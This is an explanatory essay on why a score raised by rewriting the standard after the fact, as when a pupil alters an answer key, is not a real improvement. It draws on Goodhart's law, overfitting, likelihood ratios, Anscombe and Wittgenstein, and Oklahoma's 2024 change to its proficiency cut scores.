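# Rewriting the test after failing it: when a better score is not a real improvement

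## What does the quiz example say, and how does it differ from teaching to the test?

Schools, governments and companies keep scores because the things they care about are usually hard to see. A teacher can't directly see what a pupil knows, so she sets an exam and goes by the mark. The mark can go up because the pupil has learned something or because somebody has changed how the marking works. A school quiz is the common example of the second.

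A pupil takes a ten-question quiz on multiplication and gets four answers right. One of his mistakes is writing 54 for 7×8. He then gets hold of the answer key, changes 56 to 54, changes five more entries to match his other mistakes, and marks the quiz again. He now has ten out of ten, but he still thinks that 7×8 is 54. People use this example to criticise anyone who raises a score by changing the standard instead of improving what it was meant to measure.

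The goal is what people want to improve, which in the quiz example is the pupil's knowledge of multiplication. A measure is a procedure that turns performance into a number or a verdict. Here, a teacher sets ten questions, compares the answers with a key and counts the matches. The mark is a proxy, meaning a measure that stands in for a goal nobody can observe directly. The performance is what is being judged, in this case the pupil's ten answers. The standard is the part of the measure that the marker compares the performance with. In the quiz it is the answer key, but elsewhere it may be a pass mark, an official definition, a baseline or a set of weights.

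Rewriting the standard means changing it after seeing the performance, so that the same performance scores better. In the quiz example, the answer key changes while the pupil's answers and knowledge stay the same.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. The quiz fits this law less closely than many people would think, and the law's original context helps explain why.

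Charles Goodhart is a British economist who worked on central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the money in an economy) that had so far shown the most stable relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, most severely for the aggregates chosen as targets. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short entry, Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. He writes that he meant this as a humorous throwaway line and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

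The wording most people now quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is her paper on the spread of audit in British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart as everyone comes to expect one.

Donald T. Campbell, an American social scientist, had a different concern, which was how a society can tell whether its reform projects work. He stated his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper he had first presented in Hungary in 1974; the journal version is Campbell (1979). The law says that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."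 Strathern's wording doesn't mention this second effect, the damage to the schooling, policing or medicine being measured.

Campbell granted that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators where teaching goes on as normal. In *What Is Campbell's Law*, the education historian Diane Ravitch (2012) uses the harsher half of his view to explain why high-stakes testing promotes cheating, a narrower curriculum and teaching to the test. She may be right about the pressure, but cheating and teaching to the test are different acts, and a law that covers both is not much help in telling them apart.

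### Five ways a score can rise

Suppose a score has gone up. At least five things could have happened.

1. The thing itself improved. The pupil practises his tables, sits a quiz on them and gets nine out of ten because he now knows them.

2. Somebody aimed at a fixed test. *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"*, an essay on an online forum, imagines an education department whose multiplication exam always asks the same two questions, 5×5 and 7×8. Teachers drill the two answers, and a generation of pupils leaves school unable to work out 6×6.

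3. Somebody changed who is in the count. A school could raise its average by keeping its weakest pupils at home on exam day. Young (2025), in *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving*, describes a surgical department with a six-month target for waiting times. When six months are up, the department sends patients back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarts the clock. They drop out of the group that has waited too long, and they still have not had their operations.

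4. Somebody rewrote the standard. This is the quiz.

5. Somebody falsified the record. The key still has 56, the pupil's sheet still has 54, and the teacher enters ten out of ten in the mark book anyway.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. The restarted clock in Young's example looks much like a new baseline, which would make it a rewritten standard. The distinctions are still useful because each kind of case leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

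Teaching to the test does change the pupils' performance. The drilled pupils used to get 7×8 wrong and now get it right, and a teacher who marks their sheets against the key makes no mistake. The error comes afterwards, when somebody infers from two correct answers that the pupils know the other ninety-eight products in the table. A contributor to the same forum discussion recalls a purer case from a university entrance exam that ran over several days. The multiple-choice answers leaked on the early days, and later candidates memorised the string of letters. They could score well with no knowledge of the subject, although nobody had changed the answer key.

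Fresh questions counter teaching to the test. The forum essay suggests drawing six multiplication problems at random every year, one trivial, one easy, two medium and two hard, so that the best way to prepare is to learn the whole table. The contributor whose exam was leaking made four versions a day and shuffled the order of the answers. Neither fix would stop the pupil who can rewrite the answer key, since he can rewrite the new key too. Stopping him requires locking the key away, which does nothing about drilling. Both problems get worse when teachers write the exams that others use to judge their teaching. The essay treats this as a conflict of interest and recommends independent testing.

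Rewriting the standard is closer to falsifying the record than to teaching to the test, because in both the performance doesn't change. But a false mark is easier to detect. Anyone who checks the sheet against the key will find six errors, even if the teacher recorded a better score. Once the pupil has rewritten the key, every check gives ten out of ten, and an inspector would need the old key to notice anything. A rewritten standard is also easier to defend than a forged mark, since keys sometimes contain mistakes that somebody has to correct.

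### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect. In the paper's notation, G(s) is the value of the goal when the world is in state s, and M(s) is the value of the proxy in that state. A "regulator", the paper's word for whoever is steering, cannot act on G directly, so the regulator picks a threshold c and accepts only states where M(s) ≥ c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relation between goal and proxy collapse.

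The regressional kind requires only random error. If M is G plus a random error, selecting for high M also selects for errors that raise M. Suppose exam marks are the sum of knowledge and luck, which both follow a bell curve and vary equally. Pupils who score 20 points above the average will then be, on average, only 10 points above it in knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact measure.

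Extremal effects appear at the far end of the scale, where an ordinary relation stops holding. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule connecting its readings with storm damage fails in the storms that matter. The rule can also fail with an accurate gauge if people based it on too few observations or made it too simple.

Causal effects come from the regulator's intervention. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy spot may slow the wind the plan relied on. A teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique may raise their marks on two different exams, but marks on one will then probably predict marks on the other less well. Manheim and Garrabrant also include metric manipulation here, where the regulator sets the value of M directly, as when a teacher changes test scores or grades. Nobody learns anything from the change, and the grades stop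 being a useful guide to learning.

Adversarial effects require other people with their own aims. Campbell's law is one example, and the "cobra effect" is another, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, tell a similar story about Hanoi in 1902. French officials, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent per tail instead. Soon tailless rats were running about the city, and some residents were farming rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats, and the rat population surged.

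In nearly all of these cases, M stays the same. Under the tail bounty, a tail was still worth a cent, but the number of tails and the way people got them changed. The world moves from state s₀ to state s₁, and M(s₁) is higher than M(s₀), while G rises by less than the score would suggest, stays the same, or falls. In the quiz example, the state remains s₀ as far as the pupil's answers and knowledge go. The pupil replaces M with a new function M′, chosen so that M′(s₀) is higher than M(s₀), while G(s₀) does not change.

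Metric manipulation is the closest case to the quiz example, but the two still differ. A teacher who alters a grade falsifies the record, overriding the result of the marking rule without changing the rule itself. In the quiz example, as in the four variants, the score rises without a matching gain in the goal and becomes a worse measure of it.

It may also share a motive. Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have set a target often feel an incentive to show that they have met it, and may ignore it when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result. Such an authority is both examiner and candidate, as the pupil is once he has the key.

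### Overfitting, and when a fixed proxy does harm

John and colleagues argue that wherever people or processes reward or select on an imperfect proxy, there is pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, even if nobody means to game it. The clearest example comes from machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs adjust their own internal numbers to do better on a set of examples.

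Suppose a researcher wants a program that can tell cats from dogs in photographs it has never processed before. She trains it on one collection of labelled pictures and holds back another to check the result. During training, the program adjusts itself to reduce an error score on the training pictures. The error score is a proxy for accuracy, and the training pictures are a proxy for future photographs. For a while, the error falls and accuracy on the held-back pictures rises. Once the program has learned what the two collections have in common, it begins to fit accidental features of the training pictures, such as a sofa that appears behind several of the cats. The training error keeps falling but accuracy on the held-back pictures stalls, which researchers call overfitting.

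Often the accuracy on the held-back pictures then gets worse. This goes beyond Strathern's version of the law, because the measure doesn't just stop being informative; the goal itself deteriorates while the proxy keeps improving. For example, if a graph has ten points, a curve with four adjustable numbers will miss most of them slightly and give sensible values in between. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, but to do so it may swing wildly in the gaps, which makes its predictions for new points terrible. Much larger models often fit all ten points and stay smooth between them. The usual precaution is to watch the accuracy on the held-back pictures and stop training when it starts to fall.

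Overfitting is the machine-learning equivalent of teaching to the test, and the labels on the training pictures stay the same throughout. In the equivalent of the quiz example, the program would change a picture's label from "dog" to "cat" each time it mistook a dog for a cat.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, examines how general the damage is. It starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has a number of good features, each with a lowest possible level, and resources are limited. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy covers only some of them, usually because the rest are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if maximising the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest level in that state. If an omitted feature were still above its lowest level, lowering it a little would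 free some resources without changing the proxy score. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy includes would raise the score, so the score had not yet reached its maximum.

Whether that does harm depends on how much the omitted features were worth. Neth works through a case with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where true utility is x + y and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state within the budget has both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If people can measure only happiness and maximise that, they end up with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, for a total of about 4.25. Maximising this proxy leaves them worse off if they began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better off if they began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

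Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness to identify the harmful cases. Roughly, it requires that continuing to trade features against one another eventually either exceeds the budget or pushes utility below any given level. Neth finds the condition too weak because it holds in the happiness example from either starting point, so it cannot distinguish the loss from the gain. Neth also finds it too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can surely do damage even when utility has one.

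Neth offers two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best state has at least one omitted feature above its floor, so maximising the proxy never leads to a best state. Actual Balance is more demanding. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that any feasible state with that feature at its floor would be worse than today's. If that holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The happiness example satisfies Actual Balance from a start of 3 and 3, because no state without beauty can score above 4.25, but fails it from a start of 2 and 2. Neth's more familiar illustration is a university department that maximises its publication count. Its research may improve at first, but the department later fills journals with variations of the same paper.

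These results concern the long run, without specifying how long that is. They also leave out uncertainty and outside events. Moderately optimizing a decent proxy may do a lot of good. Neth advises stopping when things seem to be getting worse and looking for a better proxy, but admits that it can be hard to tell when that point has come.

Neth also defends some people accused of moving the goalposts. When a computer passes a test of intelligence without being generally intelligent, Neth sees critics who then ask for a different test as updating a proxy that turned out to be imperfect. That change makes the same performance look worse, so it is not a rewritten standard in the sense used here. But if a result can show that a measure was too generous, it can presumably also show that one was too harsh.

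### Three hard cases

Grading on a curve covers two different practices. In one, the teacher announces before the exam that the top tenth of the class will get an A. Each pupil is then judged against his classmates, so a class that learned nothing would get as many A's as a class that learned everything. But the teacher hasn't rewritten the standard, because she set it in advance. In the other practice, the teacher sees poor marks and adds 15 points to each. That is rewriting the standard, because she acted after seeing the performance, and a pupil who failed with 50 when the pass mark was 60 now passes with 65. How much this matters depends on her goal. If she wants to rank the class, the order stays the same, unless several pupils reach the maximum score. If she wants to know whether they can do algebra, she learns nothing new from the higher marks.

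Dropping a bad question is a more awkward case. After marking a ten-question quiz, a teacher finds that one question has a misprint and strikes it out. A pupil who had seven right and missed that question goes from 70 percent to 78, seven out of nine, without changing any answers. By the definition, this is a rewritten standard. Yet the teacher could identify the misprint without seeing any answer sheets. Dropping the question can also lower a score. Another pupil with seven right, one of them on the misprinted question, falls to six out of nine, or 67 percent. So the phrase "rewriting the standard" has to describe an act and leave open whether the act was justified, as it may well be when the answer key was wrong.

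Retaking the quiz produces a new performance without changing the standard. If the pupil went home and studied, and the second quiz has fresh questions, a better mark is good evidence that he has learned something. If the questions are the same, he may have memorised ten answers, and the retake amounts to aiming at a fixed test. When only the best attempt counts, repeated attempts also let luck raise the score. A pupil who guesses at ten true-or-false questions has about a 5 percent chance of getting eight or more right. If he gets five attempts, with new questions each time, his chance of reaching eight at least once is nearly 25 percent. This is the regressional effect again, and it occurs even though the answer key hasn't changed. It also resembles keeping weak pupils at home on exam day, except that failed attempts are left out of the count instead of weak pupils.

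## Why is a higher score on a rewritten test not an improvement?

Most people would readily agree that the pupil with the altered answer key has learned nothing. Setting out the reasoning step by step still helps, because people who defend a changed pass mark or definition tend to accept most of the steps, and we can then identify the one they reject.

1. The goal is distinct from the score.
2. A score depends on both the performance and the standard.
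3. Rewriting the standard changes only the standard.
4. So the rise in the score is not an improvement in the goal.
5. A higher score is evidence of an improvement only if it is more likely when there has been an improvement than when there has not.
6. Someone who rewrites the standard to fit the performance gets the higher score in either case.
7. So the rise is not evidence of an improvement either.

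The argument's easiest step to challenge is its separation of the goal from the score, because for some tests nobody can name a goal other than doing well on them. The argument also assumes that only the standard changes, which is true in the quiz example because it was set up that way. Outside the classroom, performance usually changes too while officials revise a definition, so anyone reading the new figure has to work out how much of the rise came from performance and how much from the new definition.

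The conclusion also doesn't depend on which answer key is better. Even if the old key was wrong and the pupil deserved ten all along, correcting it didn't teach him any multiplication.

A change of standard can raise a score without improving anything, yet leave the evidence intact. When a weather station switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a reading of 20 becomes 68. The air is no warmer, but anyone can convert the number back. A teacher who adds 15 points to every mark also preserves the information, provided nobody hits the maximum. The pupil with the key destroys information, because once every sheet scores ten, no formula can turn his ten back into a four.

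### What ten out of ten is worth as evidence

Suppose each of the ten questions has four options. A pupil who guesses at random has a one-in-four chance on each question, so he gets all ten right about once in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, tries. A pupil who knows his tables gets all ten right every time, if we ignore careless mistakes. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the pupil knows his tables, divided by its probability if he is guessing. For a perfect score, it is 1,048,576.

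The teacher multiplies the ratio by the odds she would have given before the test. Say she thinks that only one pupil in a thousand knows the tables and the rest guess, so the odds are 999 to 1 against any particular pupil knowing them. After he gets all ten questions right, the odds are about 1,050 to 1 that he knows them.

Now suppose that each pupil copies the key from his own answer sheet. A pupil who knows his tables and a pupil who guessed will both score ten. The probability of that score is 1 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds after the quiz are still 999 to 1 against.

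This also harms the pupils who did know their tables. Suppose three pupils in a class of thirty know them and the rest guess. Under the original key, a perfect score almost certainly belongs to one of the three. If the school copies each pupil's key from his own sheet, everyone gets a perfect score, and an employer who picks one at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding someone who can multiply, the same chance he would have had without the test.

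In the original example, the pupil's new score is no evidence of what he knew, even though he changed only six entries and left four alone. He chose which entries to change by looking at his mistakes, so he would have scored ten however many he had got right. With two right he would have changed eight entries, and with none right, all ten. If he had chosen those six entries before the quiz, the score would still be some evidence, because a guesser would need to get the other four right, and with four options each that would happen about once in 256 tries. The only remaining evidence is in the alterations, since a teacher who finds six crossings-out in the key can work out that he originally got four right.

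Usually the teacher doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the answer key, and even a small chance of it makes a perfect score much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that any given pupil has rewritten the key. A guesser now scores ten about once in a hundred times, nearly always by tampering, and the likelihood ratio falls from over a million to about 100. The pupil who began at 999 to 1 against is still about 10 to 1 against after a perfect score. A longer quiz hardly helps. With twenty questions, an honest guesser's chance of full marks drops below one in a trillion, but the ratio stays at about 100, because rewriting the key works as well on twenty questions as on ten. Past a certain point, a school that wants to trust its marks would do better to secure the key than to write more questions.

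Lowering a pass mark is a milder kind of rewriting, because the test keeps more of its value as evidence. Suppose a guesser and a fairly good pupil, who gets each question right nine times in ten, take the same test. If the pass mark is eight, the guesser passes about once in 2,400 tries and the good pupil passes 93 percent of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2,200. If the school lowers the pass mark to three, the guesser passes nearly half the time and the good pupil practically always, so the ratio falls to about 2. A fail is now close to proof of ignorance, since the good pupil would fail only about once in 2.7 million tries. A low pass mark may therefore be a sensible way to find the pupils who need help, but it is a poor way to find those who know the subject. The jump in the pass rate on the day the school lowers the mark is still not an improvement in the pupils'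 arithmetic.

### Dividing a rise between the pupil and the key

In most real disputes, both the performance and the standard have changed. Let S(a, k) be the score for answers a under key k. Let a₁ and a₂ be the answers from the first and second sittings, and let k₁ and k₂ be the old and new keys.

Suppose a pupil gets 4 at the first sitting under the old key. Before the second sitting somebody changes the key, and the pupil gets 9. The school reports a rise of 5. A sceptical parent then marks the second set of answers by the old key and finds that they score only 5. She can now divide the rise:

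S(a₂, k₂) − S(a₁, k₁) = [S(a₂, k₁) − S(a₁, k₁)] + [S(a₂, k₂) − S(a₂, k₁)]

9 − 4 = (5 − 4) + (9 − 5) = 1 + 4

The first bracket is the performance part, because only the answers change in it, and the second is the standard part, because only the key changes. The pupil earned one of the five extra marks, and the other four came from the new key.

The school may object that she should have used the new key for the comparison. If the answers from the first sitting score 7 under that key, the performance part is 9 − 7 = 2 and the standard part is 7 − 4 = 3. All four scores and the arithmetic in both versions are correct.

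| | Old key | New key |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 4 | 7 |
| Second answers | 5 | 9 |

The parent and the school disagree about one mark, and going through the questions can show why. Say the two keys agree on six questions and differ on four. At the first sitting, the pupil got four of the six right. On three of the altered questions, he gave wrong answers that somebody later wrote into the new key. On the fourth, 7×8, he put 49, which is wrong under both keys. At the second sitting, he got five of the six right, repeated his three wrong answers, and put 54 for 7×8, which is also the answer in the new key.

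Changing the answer from 49 to 54 earns nothing under the old key and one mark under the new key. The parent attributes that mark to the new key, while the school attributes it to progress. The parent is right because 7×8 is 56, so the pupil has replaced one wrong answer with another. If the new key had corrected the old one, the school would have been right. Choosing a key for the comparison therefore means deciding which is the better guide to the goal, and subtracting scores can't settle that. Averaging the two results, to report 1.5 for performance and 3.5 for the standard, avoids the choice and treats the keys equally, but it gives the pupil half a mark for an answer that is either right or wrong.

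The difficulty disappears when the change of standard adds the same number of points to every score. Suppose a pupil goes from 50 to 58 on an unchanged exam, and the teacher then adds 15 points to every mark, bringing his to 73. Under either standard, 8 points of the rise come from the pupil's improvement and 15 from the new marking. The difficulty also disappears in the original quiz, because the answers given never changed. Whichever key is used, all 6 points of the rise from four to ten come from the change of key.

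A higher score can also hide a worse performance. Suppose a pupil scores 6 on a first attempt and 5 on a second under the old key, but the new key gives the second attempt 8. The school can report a gain of two marks, although the pupil did one mark worse and the new key added three. Without more information, a higher score under a new standard does not show whether performance improved, stayed the same or got worse.

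The extra information comes from rescoring, which means marking the old performance by the new standard, or the new performance by the old one, so that the two scores are comparable. The school needed the old answer sheets for the first method, and the parent needed the old key for the second. If the school has thrown both away, an outsider can't tell how much of the rise from 4 to 9 came from better performance and how much from the change in standard.

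### Anscombe's shopping list

When an answer and a key don't match, somebody has to decide which to change. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe gives an example of the same choice in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, making a second list of what the man puts in his basket.

The two lists may be word for word the same, but they serve different purposes. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, his list is wrong and he should correct it. If the shopper has "butter" on his list and has bought margarine, the mistake is in the shopping. Changing "butter" to "margarine" would make his list match the basket, but he still wouldn't have the butter. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its account of the example.

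An answer key is both a standard for the pupil's answers and a record of facts about multiplication. The pupil is supposed to change his answers when they differ from the key, but if the teacher typed 65 where she meant 56, she should correct the key. The pupil confuses these two uses. He changes the key to match whatever he wrote, as if it were a record of his answers, then grades himself against it and takes the match as a sign that he did well.

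*Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'* (2010) points out that Anscombe's shopping list leads directly into her idea of practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are doing without having to watch themselves do it. She was not writing about exams, so applying the list to tests extends her point. The comparison is imperfect because a shopper who wrote his own list can sensibly change it if he decides he would rather have margarine, but nobody can decide that 7×8 is 54. Pass marks and official definitions fall between these cases. People choose them, but usually for a reason, and a disappointing result does not by itself weaken that reason.

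### Wittgenstein on checking a thing against itself

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains an extreme case of a standard that can never conflict with what it judges. He imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" on every day that he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation and tries to fix the connection in his memory. When he writes "S" again a week later, he has only his own impression to go on in deciding whether this is the same sensation. One would like to say, he writes, that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and he takes this to mean that we can't talk about being right here.

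A few paragraphs later, Wittgenstein describes someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check by picturing the page of the timetable. That helps only if the remembered page is correct, and the person has no way of testing it. "Justification consists in appealing to something independent," Wittgenstein writes. He compares picturing the page to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

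Marking answers against a key copied from them is like checking a newspaper story against another copy of the same paper. All ten answers will match, but the marker has only compared each answer with itself, so the score is no evidence that the answers are correct. Having a colleague mark the sheet again with the same key, however carefully, would add no evidence either.

Wittgenstein mentions a person who guesses the time by moving the hand of a clock until its position strikes him as right. This is harmless as long as he remembers what he did, but someone else who looks at the clock may mistake his guess for the actual time. A score on a rewritten test misleads outsiders in the same way, because they can't tell from the score how it was produced.

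These remarks come from a discussion of private language, meaning a language that only its speaker could ever understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that every reading of that discussion, including its own, is controversial. Anybody can read an answer key, however, so the pupil had an independent check, which the man with the diary never had, and wrote over it. Wittgenstein's drastic conclusion therefore doesn't carry over to the quiz, where it makes sense to call 54 wrong. A more modest requirement does carry over, that a check must be able to show that what it checks is wrong. The likelihood ratio leads to the same requirement, and the criticism of the pupil doesn't depend on philosophers agreeing about private languages.

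It also matters whether the pupil alters the key once or every time. If he alters it only once, the key is still a standard, though a bad one, because his later answers can conflict with it. If he rewrites it to match every new answer sheet, he is much closer to the man with the diary, because no answer could count as a mistake.

### Could an easier standard lead to real improvement?

Perhaps a pupil who gets four out of ten decides that he is no good at arithmetic and stops trying, whereas with ten out of ten he would have enjoyed it and practised. He would then have learned more under the easier standard, and a critic who dismissed the higher mark as worthless would have missed this benefit.

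A higher mark may well encourage a pupil to learn more, but the higher mark is not itself an improvement. Suppose the answer key changes on Monday, and a pupil's arithmetic mark goes from four to ten. He knows no more that evening than he did that morning. Encouraged, he practises all week, and by Friday he knows more. He improved during the week, though Monday's six extra marks may have helped to cause this, as a compliment might have done.

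To tell whether the week of practice helped, someone needs a measure that has stayed the same. Suppose the pupil now knows all ten answers. The key he altered on Monday has six wrong answers, so he scores four. His mark has fallen from ten to four because he learned his tables. If he alters the key again on Friday, he scores ten, as he would have without any practice. Only the original key, or another sound test of the same tables, will show that he has improved.

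Re-marking an old quiz encourages a pupil only if he believes the new mark reflects what he knows. He will find that difficult if he forged the key himself, and a teacher who raises the mark for him may have to keep quiet about how she did it. A lower pass mark can openly motivate pupils who would otherwise give up, because it brings a pass within reach. But they have to hear about it before they study, so this is an argument for making the next exam easier and doesn't support re-marking the last one.

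Even a rise on an unchanged test would not show that encouragement was the cause, since the pupil also had lessons that week. To test the idea, a school could take two hundred pupils, choose half at random to be marked by the easier standard, and mark the rest by the ordinary one. At the end of term, all two hundred would sit the same test, marked with the same key. If the first group averaged 6.5 and the second 6.0, the easier standard would have raised scores by about half a mark, though some of that difference could be due to chance. The easier standard could also lower scores, because a pupil who already has ten out of ten may see no reason to practise. Which effect is larger may differ from one pupil to the next.

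## What happened when American states changed their pass marks?

Every American state tests its pupils in reading and maths from third to eighth grade (roughly ages eight to fourteen) and reports how many are "proficient". Federal law requires the tests but lets each state choose its cut scores, the lowest scores that earn labels such as "proficient".

The usual outside check is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils in all fifty states takes every two years. Pupils and schools don't get individual results, so teachers have little reason to drill for it, and no state can change NAEP's cut scores. Its levels are called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Proficient is demanding, and the officials who run the test warn that it doesn't mean "at grade level", but many states use the same word for an easier standard. NAEP is therefore more useful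 for checking whether a state's pupils have improved than for deciding how many ought to pass.

### How a panel of teachers sets a cut score

In June 2024, 66 Oklahoma educators, most of them teachers, spent a week setting new cut scores for the state's reading and maths tests. They worked in six panels, each covering two grades in one subject, according to the *2024 Oklahoma Standard Setting Report* (2024) by Cognia, the testing company.

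Each panel got a booklet of real test questions, which Cognia had ordered by difficulty using pupils' past answers. The panellists also had written descriptions of what pupils at each level can do. For every question, they decided whether it called for Basic, Proficient or Advanced skills. Cognia then fitted a curve to their decisions to find the point where the questions changed from Basic to Proficient, and that point became the cut score.

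The descriptions are vague enough that two conscientious teachers could easily draw the line between levels in different places. A Basic third grader can "identify" whether an author wants to entertain, inform or persuade, while a Proficient one can "determine" it. All three levels include using context clues to clarify the meaning of words, in identical wording.

The panels went through the booklet three times and discussed their disagreements in between. Before the second round they saw benchmarks, suggested ranges for the cut scores prepared by specialists from Cognia and the state education department. Cognia didn't show them how many pupils would pass until after the third round. So the teachers weren't choosing cut scores to get a pass rate they liked, at least not directly.

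A smaller group then compared the grades. Its members agreed that it was harder to be proficient in fifth-grade reading than in fourth-grade reading, yet under the panels' cut scores 59 percent of fifth graders would be proficient and only 47 percent of fourth graders. Cognia raised the fifth-grade cut score, which lowered the share of proficient fifth graders to 46 percent. In July the Commission for Educational Quality and Accountability, the state board with the final say, approved the full set of cut scores.

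### Oklahoma lowers the bar

The education department applied the new cut scores to tests that pupils had already taken that spring. In August 2024 it reported that 51 percent of third graders were proficient in reading. Under the old cut scores, the figure would have been 28 percent, about the same as the year before.

Fifth-grade reading results show the split between performance and standard. The published proficiency rate rose 18 points, from 28 percent in 2023 to 46 percent in 2024. Under the old cut scores, the 2024 rate would have been 26 percent, so slightly weaker performance lowered the rate by 2 points and the new standard raised it by 20.

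Some accounts of the case give a bigger jump. *Oklahoma's education department quietly made changes that will cause big jumps* (2024), an article on the website of the public radio station KGOU, puts the new fifth-grade rate at 59 percent, which was the panel's figure before Cognia's adjustment. That rate would make the rise 31 points and the part due to the changed standard 33 points. *School Spring Test Scores Released* (Palmer, 2024) reports statewide reading rates of 39 to 51 percent, so no grade officially reached 59.

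Reading rates rose more than maths rates because the department had lowered the reading cut score further. On Cognia's scale of pupil ability, the third-grade cut score fell by 0.63 in reading and 0.13 in maths. Depending on the grade, the new cut scores added 14 to 23 points to the reading rates and 4 to 10 points to the maths rates. Nearly a quarter of the state's third graders had reading scores between the old cut score and the new one. Scores cluster around the middle, so moving a cut score through the middle changes the label of many pupils.

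The department published the higher rates without mentioning any of this. School leaders could tell something had happened. Rick Cobb, a district superintendent, told KGOU that schools were probably making up some of the learning lost in the pandemic, but "we didn't reverse 20% of it in one year."

The department had the information, because Cognia had sent it a memo shortly after the June meeting showing the 2024 pass rates under the old and new cut scores side by side. An outsider would ask for this rescoring, but the public saw it only because Oklahoma Voice, a nonprofit news outlet, obtained the new cut scores through a records request and the department's internal analysis from a source.

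The state superintendent, Ryan Walters, called the press reports "fan fiction", according to Tonkawa News, but acknowledged that the tests and scoring data were now "very different". He said there had been no public announcement because his staff were busy explaining the results to school districts. Several district leaders said they had received no such explanation.

### Who chose the lower bar, and was it too low?

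Walters later said he had told his staff not to put a "thumb on the scale". But *When setting test rigor, Oklahoma education officials wanted to avoid a 'thumb* (Sequoyah County Times, 2025) explains that the department had helped to write the benchmarks, which implied a lower pass mark. For third-grade reading, the benchmark would have made 44 percent of pupils proficient, compared with 28 percent under the old cut score. The teachers chose a still lower score, which raised the figure to 51 percent. Marianne Perie, a testing expert who had worked on Oklahoma's earlier cut scores, thought the process looked well done but said that showing teachers a target range influences the score they choose.

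It is hard to say how much this influenced the panels. They made their first round of judgements before seeing the benchmarks, so comparing the first round with the third would give some idea. Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues asked for detailed results by round for their independent review for the state, *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report*, but didn't get them.

The Oklahoma State Department of Education's official reason for new cut scores was that the state had revised what it expects pupils to learn, in 2021 for reading and 2022 for maths. The department repeated this in a 2025 press release, *Premature Cut Score Release Undermines Oklahoma's Education*, which also accused the governor and the commission's staff of political interference. The reason is weaker than it sounds, because Davis-Becker and colleagues found that the state's own technical advisers had told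 the department that the changes were minor and that new cut scores might not be necessary. In 2024 the state still expected most of what it had expected of a Proficient pupil in 2017.

The lower pass mark was not necessarily wrong. Davis-Becker and colleagues start from the principle that there are no "true" pass marks for a panel to discover. They judged the process acceptable on the evidence they had, and found that Oklahoma's new pass rates were within the range of its neighbours' rates, often near the middle. Kyle Hilterbran, superintendent of the Watonga schools, told KGOU that the drastic change made it hard to learn anything from the previous year's test, but he also thought the old pass mark had been too high.

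The case for Oklahoma's old pass mark rested mostly on NAEP. State officials use the term "honesty gap" for the difference between the share of pupils a state calls proficient and the share who reach NAEP's Proficient level. In 2024 the reading gap averaged 22 percentage points in Oklahoma and 15 across Oklahoma and its neighbours. Calling this an honesty gap assumes that NAEP's level is the right one. Oklahoma law defines a proficient pupil as one who has mastered the material for the grade and is ready for the next. By the old pass mark, nearly three-quarters of third graders weren't ready for fourth grade. That may be true, but it is a lot to infer from a match with NAEP.

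A better way to judge which pass mark fit the legal definition would be to follow the pupils who scored between the old mark and the new one. If most of them coped with the next year's reading, the old mark was too high, and if most of them struggled, the new mark was too low. Neither side in the dispute relied on such evidence.

The pupils had not improved by 23 points in a year, whichever bar was better. *State's Academic Progress Stagnant* reports that Oklahoma's 2024 NAEP results were also flat. The teachers had set the bar without seeing the pass rates, but the department had seen both sets of rates and published the higher one as if it were comparable with the previous year's.

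### The bar goes back up

In May 2025 the commission voted unanimously to drop the 2024 cut scores and restore those used from 2017 to 2023. Chad Buckendahl, one of the independent reviewers, told the commissioners that they had probably had "less than half the information" they needed when they approved the lower cut scores (Martinez-Keel, 2025, *Oklahoma board raises rigor to restore 'truth and transparency' to student testing*). In particular, nobody had shown them how far the 2024 scores would move Oklahoma from the national standard.

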